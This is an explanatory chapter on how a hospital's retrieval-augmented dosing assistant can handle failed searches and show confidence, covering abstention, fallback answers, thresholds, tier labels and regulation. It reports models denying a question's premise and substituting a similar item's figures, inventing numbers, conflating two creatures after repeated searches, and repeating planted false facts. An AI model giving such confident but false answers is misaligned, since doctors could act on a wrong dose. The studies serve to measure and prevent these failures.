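Those models date from 2024. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 questions generated from recent Wikipedia articles, with a prompt that encouraged answering "I don't know". These are the results when the retriever's top five documents did not include all the supporting ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct, of those answered |
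|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 15% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 31% | 31% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 18% | 52% | 62% |

GPT-5's share of wrong answers was almost the same whether retrieval failed or succeeded (16% when it succeeded), so a failed search mostly turned correct answers into abstentions. GPT-4.1's share of wrong answers rose from 22% to 31% when retrieval failed. Some of the failed searches had probably found part of the evidence, since GPT-5 got only about 36% of the full question set right with no documents.

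### Questions that neither source can answer

The hardest case to study is a question that neither the library nor the model can answer, because it is difficult to prove what a model doesn't know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items and whose players document them on a wiki with dated pages. Its document library is frozen at March 31, 2025. It has 300 questions about things that appeared on the wiki only later, and 700 that the frozen library can answer. The prompt allows models to use both the documents and their own knowledge, and tells them to decline if neither contains the answer.

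One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the library covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only those four and that it would need information on whether a copper version existed. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, made up the number 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor.

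Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's response a *premise denial*. The response included a claim that something doesn't exist, when the only evidence was that the model's sources didn't mention it. In a hospital, a doctor might similarly ask about a drug approved last month and read that no such drug exists, followed by the dose of one with a similar name. Such an answer looks cautious, but it contains a false statement and possibly a dangerous substitution.

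The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. They counted an abstention as correct only if the model stated that it lacked the answer and neither denied the premise nor guessed.

| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
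| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. Joren and colleagues, however, found that adding documents made models abstain less on questions that had answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without the documents and 52% with them. Much of that drop was desirable because the documents often contained the answers. When no answer is available, related pages that omit the item probably make the gap easier to detect.

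Larger and newer models were no better at abstaining correctly. Without retrieval, turning on extended reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, and just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, which reject the question's premise. If premise denials also count as abstentions, the harm from reasoning disappears. The stricter definition, which excludes them, is better for a dosing tool because a doctor might act on the denial.

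The study covers one game, and language models wrote the questions and labeled most of the responses. On a sample of 70 responses, the models' labels matched the human majority 96% of the time. The prompt did not include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the documents. A hospital could easily add such a warning, but Thakur and colleagues did not test whether it reduces premise denials.

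### Answering only from the documents

The strictest policy limits the model to the retrieved text. A doctor or an auditor can then check every claim against that text. The policy also makes responsibility clearer, since a wrong dose comes either from the document or from a misreading of it, and the hospital can correct both.

Models can be very good at following an instruction to answer only from retrieved documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model on factual questions about well-known subjects. When the model received documents, its prompt instructed it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

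| Documents supplied | Instruction | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | answer from own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Normal search results | only from the documents | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | only from the documents | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, although it could answer most of the same questions from memory. It did slightly worse even with normal search results than with no documents. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when the search had not found the answer.

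Fasolino points out that the first row can't be fairly compared with the others, because the instruction changed along with the documents. The model was following that instruction, not getting confused by the off-topic passages. The 0% therefore measures the harm the instruction does when retrieval fails, and is little evidence of how a model would behave if it were free to use both sources. The test also used only 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated, and one 8-billion-parameter model compressed to run on a laptop.

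Thakur and colleagues measured the same trade-off with nine configurations of six models, giving them only the top-ranked passage for each question. Under a documents-only prompt, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% when they could use their own knowledge. The passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the prompt had to decline many of them.

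Training a model to follow the rule also makes it decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only from documents, abstained on 89% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 36% before that training. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. The other models averaged 66% accuracy on the answerable questions it declined.

Strict grounding also does not protect against errors in the documents. Fasolino altered facts in the retrieved passages, for instance moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. The model then failed on 36% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when one passage was altered, and on 72% when all three were. Many of these failures were abstentions, but others repeated the false fact. More than half of the responses that repeated a false value also declined to answer, for example by quoting the figure and then saying the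 context was insufficient. An assistant that abstains should therefore leave out the dose, since a hurried reader may take the number and skip the disclaimer.

### Searching again

If the first search fails, the assistant can rephrase the query or search for the missing information. This is the only policy that can turn an unsourced answer into a sourced one, and it takes a few seconds of computing rather than a pharmacist's time.

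The Minecraft results show that further searching can also make models worse at abstaining. After the first search, Thakur and colleagues had each model judge whether its passages were sufficient and, if not, write follow-up queries for up to two more rounds. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on answerable questions barely improved.

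One question was about the varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that the two were the same creature, and described the Magma Cube instead. A dosing assistant could confuse two drugs from one family in the same way.

The follow-up queries themselves may not have caused the problem. In a comparison on 11 models, fetching ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated searching lowered it to 44.9%. More text on related subjects seems to give the model more material for a plausible wrong answer. The procedure also let the model answer after the last round even if the passages were still insufficient. Running the sufficiency test once more and having software act on the result might prevent some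 of these errors, but the study didn't include this step.

The small gain in accuracy may understate what a hospital would gain from a second search. The first search had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so there was little left to find. It would probably miss more in a library full of scanned protocols and local abbreviations.

Sometimes the missing fact is about the patient, so retrieving documents cannot supply it. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in simulated consultations. A "doctor" model starts with a patient's age, gender and main complaint. In each round it either gives a diagnosis or abstains and asks another question. To guide that choice, the system searches a network of more than 100,000 medical relationships drawn from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines, rather than relying on the model's own confidence.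 It keeps a ranked list of the relationships most relevant to what is known about the patient, updates the list after every reply, and shows it to the model before each decision.

Compared with leading abstention methods, this method raised diagnostic accuracy by 3.93% and shortened consultations by an average of about seven turns. The result suggests that looking for a specific missing fact works better than asking a model to rate its confidence. Still, a language model makes the final decision, and the simulated patients always answer truthfully.

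### Giving a labeled fallback answer

A fallback answer lets the model use correct knowledge that strict grounding would exclude. It is most justified when the fact is common and stable and the doctor needs it quickly. The label matters because without it the doctor may assume that a document supports the dose.

But fallback answers are less reliable than their fluent wording suggests. Even GPT-5 was wrong on a quarter of the questions it chose to answer after a failed search. The assistant therefore needs a stricter confidence threshold for them, and Joren and colleagues provide some evidence for how to set one. They trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict whether an answer would be wrong from two inputs: the model's stated confidence and the verdict on sufficiency. Written in terms of the probability *p* that the answer is right, with *c* for confidence and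 *S* equal to 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,c + s\,S$$

where *a*, *b* and *s* are numbers fitted to graded answers. Requiring *p* to reach some minimum then amounts to using two confidence thresholds, with the one for insufficient context higher by *s*/*b*. With invented values of *a* = −2, *b* = 4 and *s* = 1, and a minimum *p* of 0.8, the assistant would need a confidence of 0.60 with sufficient context and 0.85 without it.

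On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, this did better than stated confidence alone. Accuracy among the answers given rose by over 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions, and by over 10 for the smaller Gemma 2 27B when it answered only its safest ones. For Gemma on Musique, however, the fitted *s* was zero, so the verdict added nothing. The hospital has to set the gap between the two thresholds using its own graded answers.

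A second reason to set a higher threshold for unsourced answers is that doctors have no link to check them against. With the earlier penalty of 9 points for a wrong dose, the threshold is 0.90. If a link to the guideline lets doctors catch half of the wrong doses, the effective penalty drops to 4.5 and the threshold for sourced answers falls to 0.82, ignoring the time spent checking. The threshold for unsourced answers stays at 0.90.

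Developers can also train a model to choose better between its documents and its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a method that builds on GRPO, the training algorithm from the previous section. For each question, the model writes some answers without documents and some with them. The method then treats the answers written without documents as possible responses to the prompt that includes the documents. If these answers are right when the document-based answers are wrong, training makes the model more likely to give them despite the documents. The method also softens the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore its memory altogether.

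The study reports results for each combination of correct and incorrect knowledge. These are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions whose false passages contained several made-up facts. (The last two figures in the "untrained" column follow from the study's overall accuracies.)

| Model unaided | Documents | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 87% | 93% | 95% |
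| right | wrong | 20% | 47% | 80% |
| wrong | right | 60% | 72% | 69% |
| wrong | wrong | 4% | 10% | 23% |

The largest gain was, as it should be, in cases where the model's own answer was right and the documents were false. There was a slight loss compared with ordinary GRPO in cases where only the documents were right. On simpler questions about single facts, the gain over GRPO in the second row was much smaller, from 63% to 66%.

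The method was also tested on questions from China's licensing exam for pharmacists, paired with irrelevant documents. The Qwen model scored 64.5% with no documents and 62.2% with the irrelevant ones. After training, its score with the irrelevant documents rose to 67.6%. On the questions it could already answer unaided, accuracy with the irrelevant documents was 83.6% before training and 83.2% after, so the improvement came from questions it had previously got wrong. This doesn't support the paper's interpretation that Qwen had learned to reject irrelevant text. A Llama model's results fit that interpretation better, rising from 68% to 78% on the questions it already knew.

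The training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for abstaining. In the last row of the table, where neither source was right, 77% of responses did not give the correct answer. A hospital using such a model would need a separate rule for when to withhold a dose.

### Abstaining

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient is the simplest policy to explain and audit. It is also the only safe response when neither the library nor the model has the answer, and the assistant can never rule out that situation.

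In the results from Do and colleagues, GPT-5 gave 55 correct answers and 18 wrong ones for every 100 questions after failed searches. Withholding all of these answers would have been worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as a correct one did good. That is probably true for most drug doses, so abstaining is better there than showing every fallback answer. Showing only the most confident answers might still be better than abstaining, but these figures are not enough to tell.

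Software, rather than the model, should probably decide when to abstain. Joren and colleagues tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain by replacing the answers to some training questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On Musique, training reduced abstentions from 12% to 2% of questions and raised wrong answers from 59% to 75%. The researchers think better training could work, but their attempt shows that adding examples of abstention doesn't reliably make a model abstain more often.

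An abstention is more useful if it names what is missing. A message such as "No adult dose found; the library covers only children" helps the doctor decide where to look next, unlike "I cannot answer." Naming the gap also discourages premise denial, provided the message describes the search and makes no claim about which drugs exist.

### One question through a fallback rule

These policies can work together. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant for the maximum daily dose of oral paracetamol for a healthy adult, and the hospital's library does not contain the answer.

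The first search returns a dosing chart for children and the protocol for treating an overdose. A checking model lists what the passages must establish: the drug, the route, the age group and the daily maximum. The chart covers the wrong age group, so the model labels the context insufficient.

The software then searches again, specifically for the adult oral maximum, and retrieves a page about intravenous paracetamol. The checking model runs the same test and rejects the page because the route is different. Without this second test, the model might have presented the intravenous dose as the oral one, much as GPT-OSS did with the Magma Cube.

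Next, the assistant asks the model to answer without any documents, so the children's chart can't influence the dose. The model answers 4 grams. Repeated samples agree, and the confidence score is 0.96, which meets the fallback threshold of 0.90.

A high score isn't enough on its own, because a model can be confident about a dose that changed after its training. The software therefore blocks fallback answers about newly approved drugs, recently revised guidelines, children, and any dose that depends on the patient's weight, organ function or other medicines. This question involves none of these, but if the doctor had mentioned that the patient had liver disease, the assistant would have withheld the 4 grams whatever the score.

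Finally, the assistant shows the dose and states that it comes from the model's general knowledge and that no hospital document supports it. If the question had failed the threshold test or fallen under an exclusion, the assistant would have withheld the dose, reported that it found paracetamol guidance for children, overdose and intravenous use but no adult oral maximum, and offered to pass the question to the pharmacist.

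Only some of these steps have experimental support, and none of the studies tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Evidence | Design judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Test sufficiency | 93% agreement with human labels on 115 general-knowledge cases | That it works as well on dosing guidelines |
| Search again | Can find missing text, but lowered correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations | Stopping after one extra search and testing again |
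| Answer without the off-topic documents | Irrelevant text lowered two models' scores on a pharmacist exam by 2 and 4 points | Removing the text instead of telling the model to ignore it |
| Apply a stricter threshold | Combining sufficiency with confidence helped on some question sets and not others | The value of 0.90 |
| Exclude recent and patient-specific facts | Models often guess or deny the premise when asked about things newer than their knowledge | The list itself, and all of its patient-specific entries |
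| Mark the answer as unsourced | None from these studies | The whole step |
| Abstain and name the gap | Some models do this when prompted | That doctors find the named gap useful |

The exclusion list is likely to be the hardest part to maintain. Someone has to know when the model's training data ended and which guidelines have changed since, and the list goes out of date whenever a guideline is revised. A cautious hospital could instead allow fallback answers only for a short list of drugs that its pharmacists have approved. That would withhold more correct doses, but a missed update would be less likely to let a wrong one through.

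The hospital also needs separate graded answers for the fallback threshold, because scores that are reliable with good documents may not be reliable without them. If the library is good, failed searches will be rare, and collecting even the 29 error-free answers needed to certify a 10% error rate could take months. Until then, the hospital can have the assistant abstain on these questions and record its fallback answers, without showing them to users, for pharmacists to grade.

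## Turning scores into tiers and labels

When an answer passes its threshold, the doctor still needs to see how reliable it is. A raw score of 0.93 doesn't make that clear to someone who doesn't know how the system produced it or how often answers with that score are right. The hospital can sort the scores into a few tiers, measure how often the answers in each tier are right, and attach an instruction to each tier.

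### Choosing cut points and checking each tier

The best reason to put a boundary between two tiers is that doctors should act differently on either side of it. The earlier cost model gives such boundaries. If a wrong dose loses 9 points, and a check loses 0.2 points and catches 80% of errors, the assistant should withhold answers scoring below 0.71, ask for a check on those up to 0.97, and show the rest as ready to use. Doctors would then see two tiers. The dosing assistant has three, so the hospital has to decide how doctors should treat a "low" answer differently from a "medium" one. If both labels mean "check the source", one of them is probably unnecessary.

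A designer could instead call the top third of scores "high", the next third "medium" and the rest "low". The tiers then stay the same size, but "high" only means that an answer scored above the lower two thirds. If a software update made every answer worse, a third of them would still get the top label.

Wherever the boundaries fall, pharmacists need to check how often the answers in each tier are right. They should do this with graded answers that were not used to choose the boundaries. This is what such a check might find for the dosing assistant, using the invented figures from the section on thresholds.

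| Tier | Score | Correct | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 and above | 480 of 500 | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Medium | 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 of 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| Low | 0.5 to 0.7 | 90 of 150 | 60% | 52% to 67% |
| Withheld | below 0.5 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

With a tenth as many graded answers and the same shares correct, the interval for "high" would run from 87% to 99% and the one for "medium" from 61% to 91%. The hospital would know much less about how much the two tiers really differ in accuracy.

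The measured share also gives the label a meaning that doctors can use. "High: 96 of every 100 answers with this label were right when we last checked" is a claim that someone can test again next year, which isn't true of "High confidence" alone.

### What grouping loses

Tiers hide differences between the answers inside them. Suppose 300 of the 500 "high" answers scored above 0.97 and 298 of those were right, while the other 200 scored between 0.90 and 0.97 and 182 were right. The error rate is under 1% in the first group and 9% in the second, but the doctor sees the same label on both. But answers that score 0.899 and 0.901 get different labels, even though they are about equally reliable.

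The AUROC measures some of this loss. When only the label is visible, the four classes in the table have an AUROC of 0.83. Merging everything below 0.9 into one class lowers it to 0.75. A single boundary at 0.5 lowers it to 0.66, because 900 of the 1,000 answers then have the same label.

Some of the detail that tiers discard is noise. Few scoring methods are accurate enough to justify treating 0.83 and 0.86 differently, and no doctor would act on the difference anyway. The system can still record the exact score so that engineers can move the tier boundaries later.

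### A label that is right on average and wrong for children

This time, suppose that 450 of the 500 "high" answers concerned adults and 50 concerned children.

| Patients | Correct "high" answers | Share correct | Total value at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 440 of 450 | 97.8% | 350 |
| Children | 40 of 50 | 80.0% | −50 |
| All | 480 of 500 | 96.0% | 300 |

A doctor on the children's ward who sees "high" expects about one wrong dose in 25, but one in five is wrong, the same rate as in the "medium" tier as a whole. With a penalty of 9 points, showing these answers unchecked does more harm than good. The "high" tier's overall accuracy of 96% doesn't reveal the problem, because children account for only a tenth of the tier.

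Until the hospital has enough graded answers about children to set separate tier boundaries for them, it can label those answers "medium" and ask for a check. It might also print the figure for children on the label.

The hospital should probably also check kidney disease, pregnancy and each major class of drug. But if it checks many small groups, some will look bad by chance. Even if the assistant were right 96% of the time for everyone, about one in 20 groups of 50 answers would contain five or more errors. The children's result is very unlikely to be due to chance, since only about one such group in 40,000 would contain ten or more errors.

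### Percentages, words, colors and phrasing

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes numerical, graphical and verbal ways that researchers have presented uncertainty. A dosing assistant could also mark where each answer came from.

| Format | Example | What it can express | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "93%" | Small differences between answers | Looks more precise than the score may be |
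| Word | "High confidence" | A few ordered classes | Readers supply their own meaning unless a legend defines it |
| Color | Green, amber or red | The same classes at a glance | Gives no reason, and some readers can't tell the colors apart |
| Source mark | "Hospital guideline" or "No document found" | Where the answer came from | Doesn't indicate whether the source is right or supports the claim |
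| Confidence-aligned phrasing | "The maximum is probably 4 grams" | Doubt about one particular claim | Hard to audit, because the label is part of the prose |

Confidence-aligned phrasing makes an answer's wording more definite when its score is higher and less definite when it is lower. This avoids showing a "low confidence" badge above a sentence such as "Give 4 grams a day". If a doctor pastes the sentence into a patient's notes, the word "probably" is copied too, while a colored badge may not be. But a model left to choose its own wording could write "probably" at 0.60 in one answer and at 0.95 in the next, so the software should tie each phrase to a fixed range of scores.

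Most designs will need more than one format because each conveys different information. Unlike a percentage, a source mark can show that an answer came from the model's memory, but it can't show that the model may have misread a source. The next section covers experiments on how much each format changes what doctors do.

### Three established scales

Other fields have used labels like these for years, and they define them much more carefully than most software does.

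The Surviving Sepsis Campaign rates medical evidence with GRADE, a scale of how certain a panel is about the size of a treatment's effect on one outcome, such as death within a month.

| GRADE level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
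| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate |

In GRADE, evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", and evidence from other studies traditionally starts at "low". The panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The levels have no percentages. Panels rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, so the sepsis panel could recommend prompt antibiotics on very low-certainty evidence.

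The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches numbers to its likelihood terms. These terms express the probability that an outcome has happened or will happen.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% |
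| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC defines its likelihood ranges to overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". It has a second scale, from very low to very high confidence, for how much evidence supports a finding and how well that evidence agrees.

On the IPCC's scale, an answer in the assistant's "high" tier would be "extremely likely" to be correct, one in the "medium" tier "likely" and one in the "low" tier "more likely than not". These terms are accurate but risky, because "likely" sounds reassuring for a dose that is wrong one time in five. A hospital can publish a probability range for each label, as the IPCC does, but use different words.

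Of the three precedents, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the closest to a dosing assistant because it rates its own output. It gives every amino acid in a protein a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The score estimates how well the predicted structure around that amino acid would match one measured in a laboratory.

| pLDDT | Band | Color |
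|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Dark blue |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | Light blue |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Yellow |
| Below 50 | Very low | Orange |

A pLDDT of 90 is a predicted score of 90 on a measure of accuracy, not a 90% chance of being right. Because the measure is strictly local, two halves of a protein can both have very high pLDDT even when AlphaFold has placed them wrongly relative to each other. AlphaFold therefore reports a separate measure, the predicted aligned error, for relative position.

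### Labels on answers, claims and words

AlphaFold gives each part of a structure its own confidence label. A dosing assistant could do the same for each claim in an answer, because a single label for a long answer can be very uninformative. If an answer makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The answer as a whole would then be labeled "low" even though every claim in it would be labeled "high".

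Labels on single claims show the doctor which part of an answer is doubtful, and labels on single words can narrow this further. In the earlier token-probability example, the assistant gave "30" a probability of 0.80 and the other tokens probabilities near 1, so it could underline only that number. But a low token probability may reflect only the choice of wording, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the underlining if answers were full of it.

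Readers look for doubt at several levels of a text. Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to read biographies and explanations of events and science written by a small language model, and to highlight whatever seemed uncertain. The participants marked single details, sentences, whole passages and relations between statements. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Labels on individual claims can miss problems like this. For example, "The guideline recommends 30 mL/kg" and "the patient weighs 120 kg" may both be correct, but multiplying them could still give the wrong volume, because the guideline calls for adjusted or ideal weight in patients with obesity.

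Highly specific details often made these readers suspicious. That suspicion is little help with doses, which are always specific. The readers were also young adults checking unfamiliar topics, and doctors would probably notice different things.

Mei and colleagues argue that pointing out doubt isn't enough, because readers still have to work out what the concern is and what to do about it. Their U-Lens system ranks the doubtful parts of a text and links each one to an explanation and some possible responses. For the dosing assistant, "medium: the guideline page is from 2021, so check for a newer one" would be more useful than "medium" alone.

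### Removing the doubtful claims

A system that scores each claim can delete those with low scores instead of labeling them. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a method that splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those that score below a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, described earlier.

For each graded answer, the method finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. If an answer's false claims scored 0.40 and 0.62, that threshold is just above 0.62. With 99 graded answers, the method takes the 90th smallest of these thresholds, as in the earlier multiple-choice example. Under the same conditions, at least 90% of new answers should contain no false claims after filtering. This is stricter than promising that 90% of the claims are true.

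An answer can meet that standard and still be unhelpful. Suppose the patient with septic shock weighs 120 kg and has a body mass index of 38, and the assistant drafts four claims.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Septic shock needs urgent treatment | 0.99 |
| The guideline recommends at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours | 0.95 |
| At the patient's actual weight, 30 mL/kg comes to 3,600 mL | 0.91 |
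| Above a body mass index of 30, use adjusted or ideal weight | 0.78 |

A threshold of 0.97 leaves only the first claim, which every emergency doctor knows. A threshold of 0.85 is more dangerous because it removes the fourth claim, the one this patient most needed, and leaves three true statements that point to too much fluid. This can happen because the filter scores each claim for truth and not for importance.

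*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses part of this problem by aiming to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. That should prevent the filter from deleting "30 mL/kg" while keeping the 3,600 mL calculated from it. The filter could still delete the warning about weight, since the other three claims make sense without it.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a newer method, which samples whole answers whose claims have a high combined score instead of deleting claims from a finished draft. These answers reached the desired level of factuality and were more useful than filtered text, especially when the claims depended heavily on each other. The calibration becomes unstable when the model has little or no chance of producing a high-scoring answer, but a dosing assistant should abstain on those questions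 anyway.

A hospital that filters claims can also list the parts that an answer to each type of question must have, such as the dose, the route, the maximum and any warning that applies to the patient. If the filter removes any required part, the assistant withholds the whole answer.

### Separate labels for evidence and model confidence

A single label for the fluid dose can't show both that the evidence is weak and that the assistant's reading of the guideline is reliable. It either omits one of these facts or combines them into a "medium" that describes neither.

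Zhang and Fu's 2026 proposal for guideline tools would have the software report the GRADE certainty for each critical outcome next to the model's confidence in its own extraction and synthesis. It would also separate statements about what studies found from judgments about what doctors should do. A dosing tool might combine the two ratings as follows.

| | Model confident in its reading | Model not confident |
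|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | Show the dose | Pass the question to a pharmacist, who may find a good answer in the source |
| **Weak evidence** | Show the dose and state that the evidence is weak | Pass the question to a pharmacist |

Showing the two ratings in separate boxes does not make either one reliable. Quicker, the system that Zhang and Fu commented on, does its own rating of the evidence and relies mostly on GPT-4o. Its ratings of bias in studies agreed poorly with those of guideline panels. It sometimes marked evidence down too far, and it once mistook a small randomized trial for an observational study, which can lower the starting grade. Only about 72% of the numbers it extracted were correct. These errors are another reason to copy a panel's published grade where there is one.

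The model's stated confidence needs checking too. Zhang and Fu suggest comparing repeated answers, comparing different models or calibrating the score against judgments from guideline panels. They want developers to count valid recommendations the system withheld as well as weak ones it issued, because a tool that defers too readily can delay care. It is uncertain whether busy doctors can read two ratings without mixing them up.

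For the fluid question, the full label might read: "Surviving Sepsis Campaign, 2026. Evidence: low certainty. Match to guideline: high (96 of 100 such answers were right)." The label includes "Match to guideline" so that readers know what the confidence refers to.

### What an abstention message should contain

A withheld answer needs a label as well. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a child with kidney disease, and the assistant finds too little to answer. It could display this:

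> The assistant has not shown a dose. The hospital library, last updated on October 1, covers children with normal kidneys and adults with kidney disease, but not children with kidney disease. This patient's record has no creatinine result from the past week. You can add a result and ask again, or call the on-call pharmacist. The assistant has not forwarded this question.

The message first states that there is no dose, then describes the search. Zhang and Fu recommend a similar statement for guideline tools, covering the databases and dates searched, any filters on language or publication type, and known gaps such as articles behind paywalls. Their reason also applies to dosing. In one test, Quicker's screening identified only about 79% of the relevant studies, so "nothing found" from such a system is weak evidence that no relevant studies exist.

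Missing patient data, such as creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), comes next. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. It also warns against information overload and advises putting the most decision-relevant details first. A long list of every document searched therefore belongs behind a link.

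The last two sentences of the message give the next step and make clear who now has the question. Without them, a doctor might wait for an answer from a pharmacist who never received the question.

As noted earlier, the draft dose should stay off the screen. The score should probably be left out too, because seeing "Confidence 0.41" could lead the doctor to wonder what the answer was without helping them find a better one. The wording of the message should depend on why no dose is shown, since a missing blood test, a drug the system doesn't cover, a low score, a safety refusal and a software fault each call for a different response.

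### What regulators want users to see

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The current FDA guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, explains how a developer can meet this criterion. It recommends giving users

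- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs the software needs, and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and what is unknown.

The third item would cover the children in the "high" tier. None of the four items calls for a confidence score. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

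The dosing assistant might qualify for some questions and not others. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include tools that recommend how to use a drug in line with its current approved labeling, and the agency wants such tools to display their source prominently. A fallback answer from the model's weights has no source to display, so it would probably not meet the fourth criterion. The fluid question is different because the FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet that criterion, since users are unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. An assistant intended for septic shock would probably count as a device, however good its labels are.

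The European Union's AI Act applies its duties to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this category covers most medical AI, including clinical decision support, because an outside body must assess most such products before they are sold.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people when appropriate and, where applicable, help the organization using the system interpret its output. They go to the hospital, which would still have to pass the relevant parts on to its doctors.

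The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article requires a confidence label on each answer, although a well-tested label would be one way to help people interpret the output.

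These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, they start on December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. CMS, another law firm, confirms that the later date applies to medical devices. The rules could change again before then, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate these devices mainly under the EU's medical-device laws and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

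## Whether people adjust their trust to confidence labels

Doctors using the dosing assistant should act on most "high" answers after a quick look and check "medium" ones against the guideline. Researchers have tested whether people adjust to labels this way, mostly in experiments on members of the public. In several experiments, labels changed how much people trusted an answer but not how often they reached the right one.

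### Measures of trust and reliance

The simplest measure is stated trust, which is usually a rating from 1 to 5. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) used a more concrete version, asking participants what percentage of their bonus they would give up to keep getting the AI's suggestions. But people don't always act on the trust they report, so most experiments also record behavior.

*Agreement* is the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the system's. It is easy to misread because it includes questions the person would have answered the same way without the system. A doctor who knows most doses by heart will agree with a good assistant even while ignoring it.

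Experimenters can avoid this problem by having people answer both before and after they see the system's answer. The cases that matter are those where either the person's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both.

| Doctor's first answer | Assistant's answer | Doctor's final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | a mistake corrected |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
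| right | wrong | right | bad advice resisted |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |

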